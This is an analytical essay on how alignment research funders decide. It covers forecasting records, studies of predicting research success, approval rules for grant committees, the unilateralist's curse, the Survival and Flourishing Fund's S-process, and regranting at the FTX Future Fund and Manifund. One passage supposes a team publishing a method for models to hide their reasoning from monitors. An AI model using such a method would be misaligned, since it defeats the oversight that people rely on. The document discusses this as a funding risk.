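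Some of GiveWell's forecasts had no result because it hadn't done the work needed to check them. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate a water chlorination programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. It didn't update the estimate in time because too little new data had arrived, though it knows what data it is waiting for. GiveWell has also posted some of its questions on Metaculus, where outsiders can forecast the same events, so it can compare its judgment with theirs. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, each question got only one forecast.

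### What grantmakers forecast and what they need to know

Prieto's examples of predictions include a grantee hiring two or three senior associates within nine months, having staff in two more European countries, and doing well enough for Open Philanthropy to want to renew the grant. These are sensible predictions to make about an organisation, but a funder choosing between alignment agendas mainly needs to know whether an agenda's approach would help align advanced AI. Meeting milestones doesn't show this, because a team can meet them all while working on the wrong problem.

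Suppose an investigator is considering a grant for AI control. She estimates an 80% chance that the team hires the researchers it needs, a 70% chance that it then produces a working protocol, a 50% chance that an AI company adopts the protocol, and a 40% chance that the protocol would stop a model capable enough to be dangerous. Multiplying these gives the grant an 11% chance of helping to stop such a model. Within a few years she will know how the first three forecasts turned out, but not the fourth. If the 40% should have been 10%, the grant was worth only a quarter of what she thought, but her Brier score won't be worse because it doesn't include that forecast. She will probably make the same mistake about every other control grant, since the 40% comes from how she thinks about control in general rather than from anything about this team.

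Staff at Open Philanthropy knew about this problem. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most of their forecasting questions were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant decision were nearly impossible, or far too much work, to state precisely. Prieto reported that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, partly because the predictions had so little bearing on decisions. He wondered whether investigators should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

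He also pointed out that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, so a grantmaker can earn an excellent score on dozens of trivial questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) describes a partial remedy, which is to forecast the outcomes of research proposals in a way that accounts for each outcome's value. The federation piloted this method with Metaculus, partly to counter peer reviewers' bias against risky research. An alignment funder could use it, but would still need to find observable outcomes to forecast.

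Some observable outcomes provide evidence about an agenda's framing. An investigator could predict whether an outside team will get a model past a control protocol within six months, or whether a method for detecting deception in one generation of models will still work on the next. If her predictions were repeatedly wrong, she would learn something about the agenda, not just the team. She would still have to judge how far the results apply to more capable systems.

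### Predicting what a trusted expert will think

Open Philanthropy also predicted a 75% chance that "[an expert we trust]" would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Questions like this seem to offer a way around the problem that nobody can observe whether research is useful, since a funder can ask an expert instead. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge could in principle settle almost any imprecise forecast, although often at great expense.

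The drawback is that the investigator is now forecasting the expert's opinion. She chose him because she trusts him, and she may trust him because they see the alignment problem the same way.

Suppose the funder makes 100 grants, 50 to each of two agendas, and half of the work in each agenda is valuable. The expert likes the first agenda's framing and dislikes the second's, so he calls 80% of the projects in the first very good and 20% of those in the second, whether or not they are valuable. An investigator who knows his taste gives each project in the first agenda an 80% chance of being called very good, and each project in the second a 20% chance. Her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.16, as good as Ben's and much better than Open Philanthropy's average. If anyone could score the same forecasts against the real value of the work, her Brier score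 would be 0.34, worse than if she had said 50% every time.

Predictions about whether the funder will want to renew a grant have the same weakness, because the investigator who makes the prediction also leads the renewal decision.

Expert opinion still has some use as an outcome. An expert who reads the finished work will notice a botched experiment or a gap in a proof, and an investigator who keeps failing to foresee such problems should trust her own judgment less. But a funder would learn more by asking experts with different framings and naming them before the research starts. If an investigator predicts her own adviser's opinion well and an outside security engineer's badly, she may have learned her circle's taste more than how to recognise good work. The engineer could also be a poor judge, so the funder would need to look at his reasons.

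### Predicting which research will work

Researchers in other fields have tested how well people predict results that later became known. In a 2018 study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academics predicted how hard online workers would work under 15 different incentives. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Senior and highly cited academics did no better than others, and the academics as a group were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives. In other projects, researchers traded bets on whether published social science findings would replicate. For 103 findings, the final market price pointed to the right answer 73% of the time.

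Both results support pooling many forecasts. But the forecasters were judging experiments with a clear design and a result due soon, and the traders could read finished papers, including their statistics.

Predicting how untried research ideas will turn out is a closer match for grantmaking. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from AI papers and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They showed 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment, to 25 researchers in natural language processing. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

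The individual answers agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore had very little consensus, and noise explains the result better than shared bias does. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could also be as high as about 60%, and nine minutes is much less time than an investigator spends on a grant.

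Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature. It correctly judged 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, leading models did no better than chance. On a harder test of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the fine-tuned system was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the system's skill extends to new ideas.

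Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. After training on past benchmark results, it picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, they left out pairs with close results, and a funder with a shortlist often has to choose between closely matched proposals.

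The models seem to learn from thousands of past results which kinds of method tend to perform better. A funder could use them to compare two proposed defenses against jailbreaks, for example, because benchmarks exist for that. Nobody has a similar collection of results showing which framings of the alignment problem were right, so a model can't be trained in the same way to choose between agendas.

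### How ratings change when someone carries out the idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas still hold after the research is done. They took 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI system. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out and then wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the results from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had rated the original proposals in much the same way.

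| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall rating, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |

At the proposal stage, the AI's ideas were rated higher on every measure, so a funder following those ratings would have preferred them as a group. After the research was done, they were rated lower. With 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell much more than those of the other ideas.

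The reviewers had shared a bias in favour of a whole class of ideas, and their comments suggest how it arose. When rating proposals, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. They noticed missing baselines and high computing costs only when they rated papers and looked at whether the method had worked. Alignment agendas are still mostly like proposals, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, so reviewers can easily end up asking how much an agenda would matter if its framing were right.

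Ideas' ratings before the research were also only weakly correlated with their ratings afterwards. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. These correlations were low partly because both sets of ratings were noisy. If each idea's average rating had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if carrying out the ideas revealed nothing new. With about 20 ideas in each group, chance could also move the correlation by 0.4 in either direction. The result is consistent with a fairly weak relationship between early and later ratings, but it doesn't establish that there is none.

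### Long-range forecasts and AI progress

The value of a research agenda often depends on what AI will be like years from now. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from past attempts. Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what would count as reliable. Most forecasts gave no probabilities, and studies rarely compared them with a simple method, such as extending a trend, to show whether the questions were hard.

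The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast political and economic events up to 25 years ahead. Their accuracy fell towards chance on questions about events roughly three to five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock chose questions with clear answers and, in many cases, an obvious base rate. Muehlhauser thought this gave some reason to expect grantmakers to do worse, since they write their own questions quickly and seldom have a base rate.

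Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of whether an alignment method will succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that its median expert had been underestimating progress on benchmarks. Experts largely share this bias, and it matters for alignment funding because some agendas take much longer than others to produce anything useful. A funder that expects slow AI progress will overrate the slow agendas, however well its staff forecast hires and milestones. However, experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about real-world capability.

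### Using a record to decide how far to shrink

A funder can use its calibration record to work out how much to discount its own estimates. In Open Philanthropy's data, with the middle of each range taken as the stated probability, predicted events happened about 8.5 percentage points more often for every 10 points of added confidence. Staff should therefore have moved their probabilities about 15% of the way towards the average, and read a forecast of 80% as roughly 77%.

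This is far less shrinkage than a reliability of 0.2 would require, because people who state probabilities have already tried to allow for their own errors. People who score proposals may not have done this, so a good record on probabilities doesn't justify using merit scores without shrinking them.

The correction is also hard to estimate for one person. With all 743 predictions, the true value of the 8.5-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 10. With 50 predictions, perhaps a year's worth for one grantmaker, the range would be about 3 to 14, which includes both severe overconfidence and some underconfidence. So a funder will usually have to apply the same correction to a whole team.

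To find the right shrinkage for merit scores, a funder could record a score for each proposal, wait until the research is finished, and ask other evaluators to score the results. It would then fit a line through the pairs of scores:

**slope = covariance of early and later scores / variance of early scores**

If the later evaluators' errors are unrelated to the early ones, only merit contributes to the covariance, and the slope estimates r. Noise in the later scores makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In the earlier example, where the variance of merit is 100 and that of errors is 300, the slope would be 100/400, or 0.25. Few alignment funders seem to keep such scores, though doing so would take little effort.

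Like the estimates of r from peer review, this estimate is too high if the later evaluators share a bias with the early ones. Suppose 100 of the 300 points of error variance come from a framing that everyone in the funder's circle accepts, and people from that circle also score the results. The framing then adds to the covariance as if it were merit, and the slope rises to 200/400, or 0.5. The funder would conclude that its scores are twice as reliable as they really are, and data from more grants would make it more confident without correcting the error.

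## Committees, vetoes and independent deciders

If everyone a funder consults shares a bias, better records can't correct it, but the funder can change who has to agree before it makes a grant. Some funders require two or more people to approve each grant. Others give several people their own budgets, so a project has to convince only one of them. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects, but also more good ones.

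### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared ways of organising evaluators who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Coefficient Giving, where a typical grant needs one sign-off besides the investigator's, is a small hierarchy. The alignment field as a whole is closer to a polyarchy, since a team that one funder rejects can apply to another, although Coefficient has most of the money.

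Suppose each evaluator approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If two evaluators must agree, they approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, it is turned down only if both evaluators reject it, so 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass.

Which rule is better depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a fifth of applications are good and each good project is worth 10:

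| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Value per application if a bad project costs 1 | Value if it costs 6 | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 30% | 1.16 | −0.04 | 37% |
| Two must agree | 49% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Either of two may approve | 91% | 51% | 1.41 | −0.63 | 31% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 22% | 1.40 | 0.53 | 48% |

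When funding a bad project causes only small losses, the best rule is to fund any project that at least one of the two evaluators approves. When the losses are large, that rule becomes the worst, and requiring both evaluators to approve becomes the best.

With two evaluators, the approval rule matters only for projects on which they disagree. In this example they disagree about 42% of good projects and 42% of bad ones, so a disputed project is as likely to be good as an average application. The funder should therefore accept a single evaluator's approval as enough only if an average application is worth funding, which is true here when the loss from a bad project is less than 2.5.

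For most alignment grants, a bad project wastes little more than the money and the researchers' time. But if the budget is tight, that money could have paid for a better project. If two evaluators must both approve a project, 17 out of 100 applications pass, and about 10 of those are good. If one approval is enough, 59 pass, and about 18 of those are good. A funder that can afford all 59 may want the extra good projects, but one that can afford only 17 should fund those that both evaluators approve.

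Zvi Mowshowitz's experience as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund suggests that money has become a tighter limit there than the supply of good applications. He reports on his blog, thezvi, that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but that by 2025 many good organisations were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them. In his *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says he would gladly have directed vastly more money than the 2026 round will have. New donors from AI companies could reverse this shift.

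A majority vote among three evaluators does nearly as well as the best rule in both cases, which makes it attractive to a funder that doesn't know how harmful its mistakes are. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their analysis to committees that require different degrees of consensus. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that using a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient. But a committee takes more work. If evaluators read a proposal one at a time and stop once the outcome is settled, a majority rule needs an average of 2.4 readings per application. The average is 1.4 if two people must agree, because the second reads only what the first approves, and 1.6 if either can approve.

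Sah and Stiglitz's 1984 working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies, even when evaluators choose their standards rationally. But they were considering whole economies, in which a bad firm usually does limited damage before it closes, whereas the damage from a bad AI project is harder to limit.

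### When evaluators copy each other

These results assume that evaluators make independent mistakes. Suppose the second evaluator copies the first 60% of the time and otherwise judges for herself, which gives their errors a correlation (ρ) of 0.6. If either can approve a project alone, they pass 78% of good projects and 38% of bad ones. When a bad project loses 1 unit of value, the value per application falls from 1.41 to 1.26, still above the 1.16 for a single evaluator.

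Copying weakens a veto just as much. With copying, two evaluators who must agree pass 62% of good projects and 22% of bad ones. If a bad project loses 6, the value under a veto falls from 0.55 to 0.20. Under either rule, the second evaluator adds only 40% of what an independent one would.

Committees have a different problem when their members share a framing. Suppose two of three evaluators think theoretical alignment research is hopeless and always reject it. A committee that decides by majority will never fund any, however good it is. If each evaluator has her own budget, the third can still fund the 70% of good theoretical projects that she recognises as good.

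Separate budgets make decisions noisier, because each evaluator acts on a single opinion. In the example, 37% of the projects that a single evaluator approves are good, compared with 48% for a majority of three. Separate budgets therefore make most sense when a funder is more worried about a shared bias than about noise. A funder could also put part of its money in separate budgets and let a committee spend the rest.

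### Local knowledge

Outsiders can help even if they judge projects exactly as the funder does, because they may know of projects the funder has never heard of. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announces a new funding platform, Oliver Habryka observes that many of the most effective grants are small and that information about grantees is scattered across the internet. Someone who has shared an office with a researcher may know that her side project is better than her official one. Sah and Stiglitz also recognised that an organisation's structure affects both which projects are available to it and how accurately it chooses among them.

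Adding a decider who knows of other projects has a different benefit from adding one whose errors are independent, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a funder knows of 50 projects, 10 of them good. She approves seven of the good ones and rejects the other three because they are theoretical and she dislikes theory. An outsider who shares her taste knows of 50 similar projects elsewhere, and he also approves seven good ones and rejects three good theoretical ones. If there is money for all the approved projects, he has doubled the number of good grants, but theory still gets nothing.

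Now suppose the outsider knows of no new projects, but his mistakes are independent of the funder's. He looks at the 50 projects she has already judged and approves about two of the three good theoretical ones. He has added fewer good grants but corrected part of her bias.

A funder can check what an outsider contributes by comparing the outsider's grants with its own records. Grants to people the funder had never heard of are evidence of local knowledge, while good grants to projects it had rejected are evidence of independent judgment. An outsider who makes only grants of the first kind may be well worth having, but the funder shouldn't count them as protection against its own framing.

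### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several people can fund a project alone, adding people raises the chance that one of them funds a harmful project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups of well-meaning agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the action more often than is best for the group. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much. In grantmaking, whoever funds a harmful project is likely to be the person who most underestimated the harm.

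Suppose ten funders consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. Independence among funders therefore makes a harmful project more likely to be funded, just as it does for a neglected agenda.

Most bad alignment research probably only wastes money. But a team might publish a way for models to hide their reasoning from monitors, intending to help others test monitors, and an attacker could use it. Funders couldn't undo the publication by ending the team's funding.

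One reply is that sensible funders will allow for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents. In the earlier example, two evaluators may each approve a project. If a bad project has a value of −4, an evaluator who likes a project should think it 37% likely to be good and worth 1.2 on average. But her approval changes the outcome only if the other evaluator has rejected the project. In that case, the chance that it is good falls back to 20%, and funding it loses 1.2 on average.

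She can avoid the mistake by asking the other evaluator first. If the two can't communicate and use the same strategy, they do best to each fund about 64% of the projects they like, chosen at random, because refusing everything would leave the good projects unfunded too. Adjusting for the curse in this way raises the value per application only from 0.19 to 0.28, whereas talking and requiring agreement raises it to 0.69. But talking also gives each of them a chance to copy the other.

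*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle of conformity they propose as a remedy. This is a real weakness in the case for general deference to the group. But the record gives less support to acting alone when the possible harms are rare and very large, because a history with few catastrophes offers little evidence about how to prevent one.

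### A veto for harm only

A funder can let evaluators make grants independently and let others block a grant for being harmful, but not for being weak, unfashionable or a poor use of money. This keeps most of the benefit of independent judgment because evaluators don't have to persuade each other that a project is promising.

To estimate the value of such a screen, suppose 20% of projects are good and have a value of 10, 75% are useless and have a value of −1, and 5% are harmful and have a value of −40. As before, each evaluator approves 70% of good projects and 30% of the others. A separate reviewer stops 80% of the harmful projects and wrongly stops some of the rest.

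| Rule | Value per application |
|---|---|
| Either of two may approve, no screen | 0.42 |
| Two must agree | 0.73 |
| Either may approve, and the screen wrongly stops 5% of other projects | 1.16 |
| Either may approve, and the screen wrongly stops 20% of other projects | 0.95 |

The screen beats a general veto unless it wrongly stops more than about 35% of harmless projects. But the calculation assumes that these mistakes are equally likely for all kinds of work. If an unfamiliar agenda makes up 5% of the harmless applications and the reviewer's false alarms all fall on it, the screen shuts it out entirely, yet the average value in the table hardly changes.

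People can also describe almost any objection to an alignment agenda as a harm. Someone who thinks control protocols will fail could argue that they give companies false confidence, and a critic of interpretability could say that it helps companies build stronger models. Either might be right, but if the reviewer can block a grant on such grounds, funding again depends on her framing of the alignment problem. A funder could limit the veto to specific harms, such as releasing dangerous code, and require written reasons, but the reviewer then couldn't block grants over some real harms that aren't on the list.

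Habryka has left vetoes out of Lightcone Commons. Evaluators and donors can criticise each other's grants but can't block them, though the platform's own nonprofit may refuse to process a particular grant. When an individual makes grants between funding rounds, each donor can choose to review them personally, have staff run through a checklist or let them go out at once. A donor could use these reviews to check only for harm, but nothing in the system would stop her from rejecting grants she merely dislikes.

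### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most developed system for letting evaluators disagree about where money should go. It calls the system the S-process, with "S" for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Tallinn was the donor for the 2025 round, which worked roughly as follows:

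1. **Entry.** Applicants could secure a place by getting a speculation grant, which a trusted person called a speculator approves.
2. **Recommenders.** Twelve took part, six on the main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness.
3. **Value curves.** For each application, a recommender entered a marginal value function, a curve that describes how much good each further dollar would do.
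4. **Discussion.** Recommenders discussed the applications and revised their curves.
5. **The donor's curves.** Tallinn entered similar curves for the recommenders, describing how much he valued letting each one direct further money.
6. **Allocation.** Software simulated the recommenders' choices and calculated a sum for each applicant.
7. **Final decision.** Tallinn could adjust the amounts before deciding what to pay.

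In the simulation, recommenders take turns giving small amounts to whichever applicant they value most at that point. As an applicant receives money, each recommender places less value on giving it more, so later money tends to go to other applicants.

Suppose two recommenders direct $100,000 each, and three projects need $100,000 each. One recommender values a theory project at 10, a control project at 0 and a monitoring project at 6. The other values them at 0, 10 and 6. If they take turns choosing, they fund theory and control. If a committee averaged their values, monitoring would come first with 6 and the others would tie at 5, leaving money for only one of the two projects that a recommender had valued at 10.

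The fund also does a little averaging. In 2025 it added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender whose allocations are based on the average of everyone's curves. The fund allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total this way, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of the total went to AI work, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

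Of the 88 recommendations the fund lists, 30 came entirely from one track. AI Safety Camp, for example, got $200,000 from the freedom track alone. Some of these projects might not have been funded under a rule that required broad agreement.

The figures don't show how much the tracks disagreed, though, because recommenders may pass over a project that others have already funded. MIRI got $1.56 million from the freedom track and only $46,000 from the main track, but its president, Nate Soares, was one of the six main-track recommenders and presumably couldn't recommend money for his own organisation.

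### Where the S-process keeps independence

The allocation step protects independent opinions well. A recommender can fund an agenda that none of the others like, and the donor can see whose judgment each grant depends on. Entry is also open to unusual work, because one speculator's approval is enough. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

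But Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the speculators, and the recommenders also serve with his agreement. If he has a blind spot, he may choose people who share it. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralised, because one good or bad decision-maker affects many of them. The quality of a panel could vary in the same way if it depends on one donor's judgment of people. Some recommenders also return, including Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, who served in both 2024 and 2025 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

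The donor's trust in particular recommenders affects how much their independence matters. The fund expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each in 2025. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, and the three fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn's curves probably account for part of this gap, though recommenders can also leave money unspent if they see too few good uses.

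In 2026, workload may have made recommenders' opinions less independent. The round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and the fund told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work. That is about nine minutes per application. One recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and that he probably read no application in full. If several recommenders read the same summary, they can all miss the same point. The fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the detailed investigations. But when one recommender investigates and the others read her notes, the fund gets fewer independent judgments than it has recommenders.

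Discussion can correct mistakes too. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. This removed an error if the original curves misstated the recommender's opinion, but it removed a dissenting view if they expressed a real doubt about large grants. Someone who thought he might be that recommender commented that the allocations had made more sense in context.

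### The newest rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds. It distributed $2 million in its first round in 2019, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For 2026, it expected to announce results for the main round in September, and for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement by the end of November.

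Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process with several donors, and expects them to give a total of $15–25 million in its first round. Tallinn has offered $10 million if others match it, and Dustin Moskovitz plans to give about $5 million. Each donor decides which evaluators to trust, so no single donor's judgment of them determines where all the money goes.

When donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a $90,000 project, the first pays $60,000 and the second $30,000. A donor therefore has less reason to hold back in the hope that someone else will pay, which should make it easier for donors to state their real preferences.

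The deciders overlap more than the number of donors suggests. Mowshowitz and Soares, who were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. The Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund plan to contribute about $2 million each, but Caleb Parikh runs both and is also an evaluator. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which rewards them for persuading donors, whether or not their recommendations turn out well. An evaluator with an unpopular framing may therefore be tempted to recommend less controversial choices.

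The Survival and Flourishing Fund said in its reply to the critic that its software records every edit, so it could easily measure how much discussion changes the outcome. It could rerun the allocation with the recommenders' curves from before their first discussion and see whether most projects with one enthusiastic backer got less money after the meetings.

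## Regranting programmes and whether they bring independent judgment

Regranting goes further than the S-process in letting people decide alone. A funder gives a budget to an outside individual, called a regrantor, who chooses the grants subject to light screening. The FTX Future Fund did this with more than a hundred people in 2022, and the nonprofit Manifund has done it on a smaller scale since 2023. Both found projects that larger funders had missed, but it is much less clear that their regrantors judged projects differently from those funders.

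### The Future Fund's 2022 experiment

The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Announcing its regranting programme, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. It wanted regrantors with "great grant ideas that we're likely to miss" and leaned towards people without easy access to money. It also said it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported.

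The fund began with about 20 regrantors in late February and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly near the lower end. Staff screened each grant mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget. The fund partly randomised who became a regrantor and who could only recommend grants.

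*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. AI accounted for 60 of these, worth $11 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

| Size of grant | Number | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million |
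| $50,000–$500,000 | 47 | $7 million |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million |

Staff thought they wouldn't have known about most of these opportunities by default. But they estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. This suggests that regrantors mostly brought the fund new information and only occasionally a different judgment. The other 20% comes to about $6 million, less than 5% of the $132 million the fund had committed by then through all its programmes.

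The 80% figure is a poor guide to small grants, though, because the 11 largest account for about three quarters of the money. Even if staff had disagreed with all 110 grants under $50,000, those would make up only a third of the $6 million. A regrantor's own opinion of a researcher probably matters most for these small grants, so a count of grants would have been more informative than a share of their value.

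The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Staff made it after reading a recommendation from someone they had chosen, which may have made some grants look more obvious than they were. On the other hand, regrantors had good reason to pick grants that staff would like. The fund chose people who shared its values and based part of their pay on whether it later funded the projects they had started.

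Staff treated the 80% as a sign that regrantors weren't wasting money. That is reasonable for a fund that mainly wants to save time, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call for applications. But for a funder worried about its own framing, such a high figure means the programme corrected little. A low figure alone wouldn't have shown that it corrected more, since regrantors can disagree with staff because they are worse judges.

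The randomisation could have produced better evidence of what discretion adds, by showing whether people with their own budgets funded projects that staff would have refused while people who could only recommend grants did not. The fund planned to review the programme systematically from October 2022. But FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The fund does not appear to have published a comparison of the two groups.

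### Manifund's programme

Manifund started regranting the following year with much less money, about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. It had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Its staff check that a grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with Manifund's mission. Unlike the Future Fund, it publishes every grant, along with the regrantor's name and usually some reasons.

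Manifund gave its 2025 regrantors budgets of at least $100,000 each and encouraged grants of $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). The money can reach a grantee within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in projects and at least five hours a month to spend on grants. It also tries to cover places and subjects that other funders neglect, and mostly avoids people who already make grants professionally. The first ten regrantors it chose included researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million (Manifund, 2026).

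For 2026 Manifund sought at least another $2 million and hoped for $5 million, enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that donors gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and the start of November. That total covers the whole platform, which other funders also use to make payments. AISTOF alone granted $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the same period. Even $7.05 million is less than 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

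Manifund has also begun to accept regrantors who bring their own money. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can join, and Manifund handles the contracts and payments, which are a nuisance for donors who want to support individuals rather than charities. It is particularly interested in staff at AI companies, who have often been among its best regrantors. Self-funded regrantors don't need to convince a donor that their taste is good, which removes one way a programme can end up selecting people who agree with its donors. But if most of them work at the same company, they may share assumptions about which alignment research is useful.

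### The case for part-time grantmakers

Manifund argues that any grantmaker can see only part of the field, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants "will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A regrantor hears about opportunities through her normal work, can approach a researcher who hasn't thought of applying, and doesn't have to persuade a committee. Adding regrantors is also easier than enlarging a foundation, which has to hire and manage staff.

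These are mostly arguments about local knowledge and speed, but Manifund also claims to add independent judgment. In 2025 it wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is sometimes "just wrong about the value of a proposal", and it doesn't consider contrarian opinions a reason to exclude a regrantor.

Joel Becker's experience as a regrantor in 2023 complicates the argument about local knowledge. He expected to benefit from an unusually large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only one other relied on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that in-person conversations matter more than the size of a network, and that the best ideas people might have suggested were too expensive to fund with part of a $50,000 budget.

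He still found work that might otherwise have gone unfunded. Three of his grantees hadn't asked anyone for money before he approached them. Two other grants, totalling $18,000 of the roughly $51,000 he allocated, went to projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed over, although he said the details were complicated. These two grants are very small, but they are better evidence of independent judgment than anything in the Future Fund's figures.

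But Becker deliberately avoided grants that required judging whether one alignment agenda was better than another. This was sensible for someone without deep expertise in any of them, though it meant that his independence did nothing to correct funders' errors in choosing among agendas. A programme made up of generalists like him could support many overlooked people without changing how the field ranks agendas.

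He also expected each regrantor's returns to diminish quickly. Someone with few leads will fund the best ones first, so the early grants look unusually strong. If he is right, Manifund would gain more from finding new regrantors than from doubling the budgets of proven ones.

### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Manifund's best-known grant went to Timaeus, a research group led by Jesse Hoogland. Timaeus studies developmental interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks by observing how structure forms inside them during training, especially in sudden steps. In its original proposal, the team asked for six months of funding to find out whether the approach was viable. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in August 2023.

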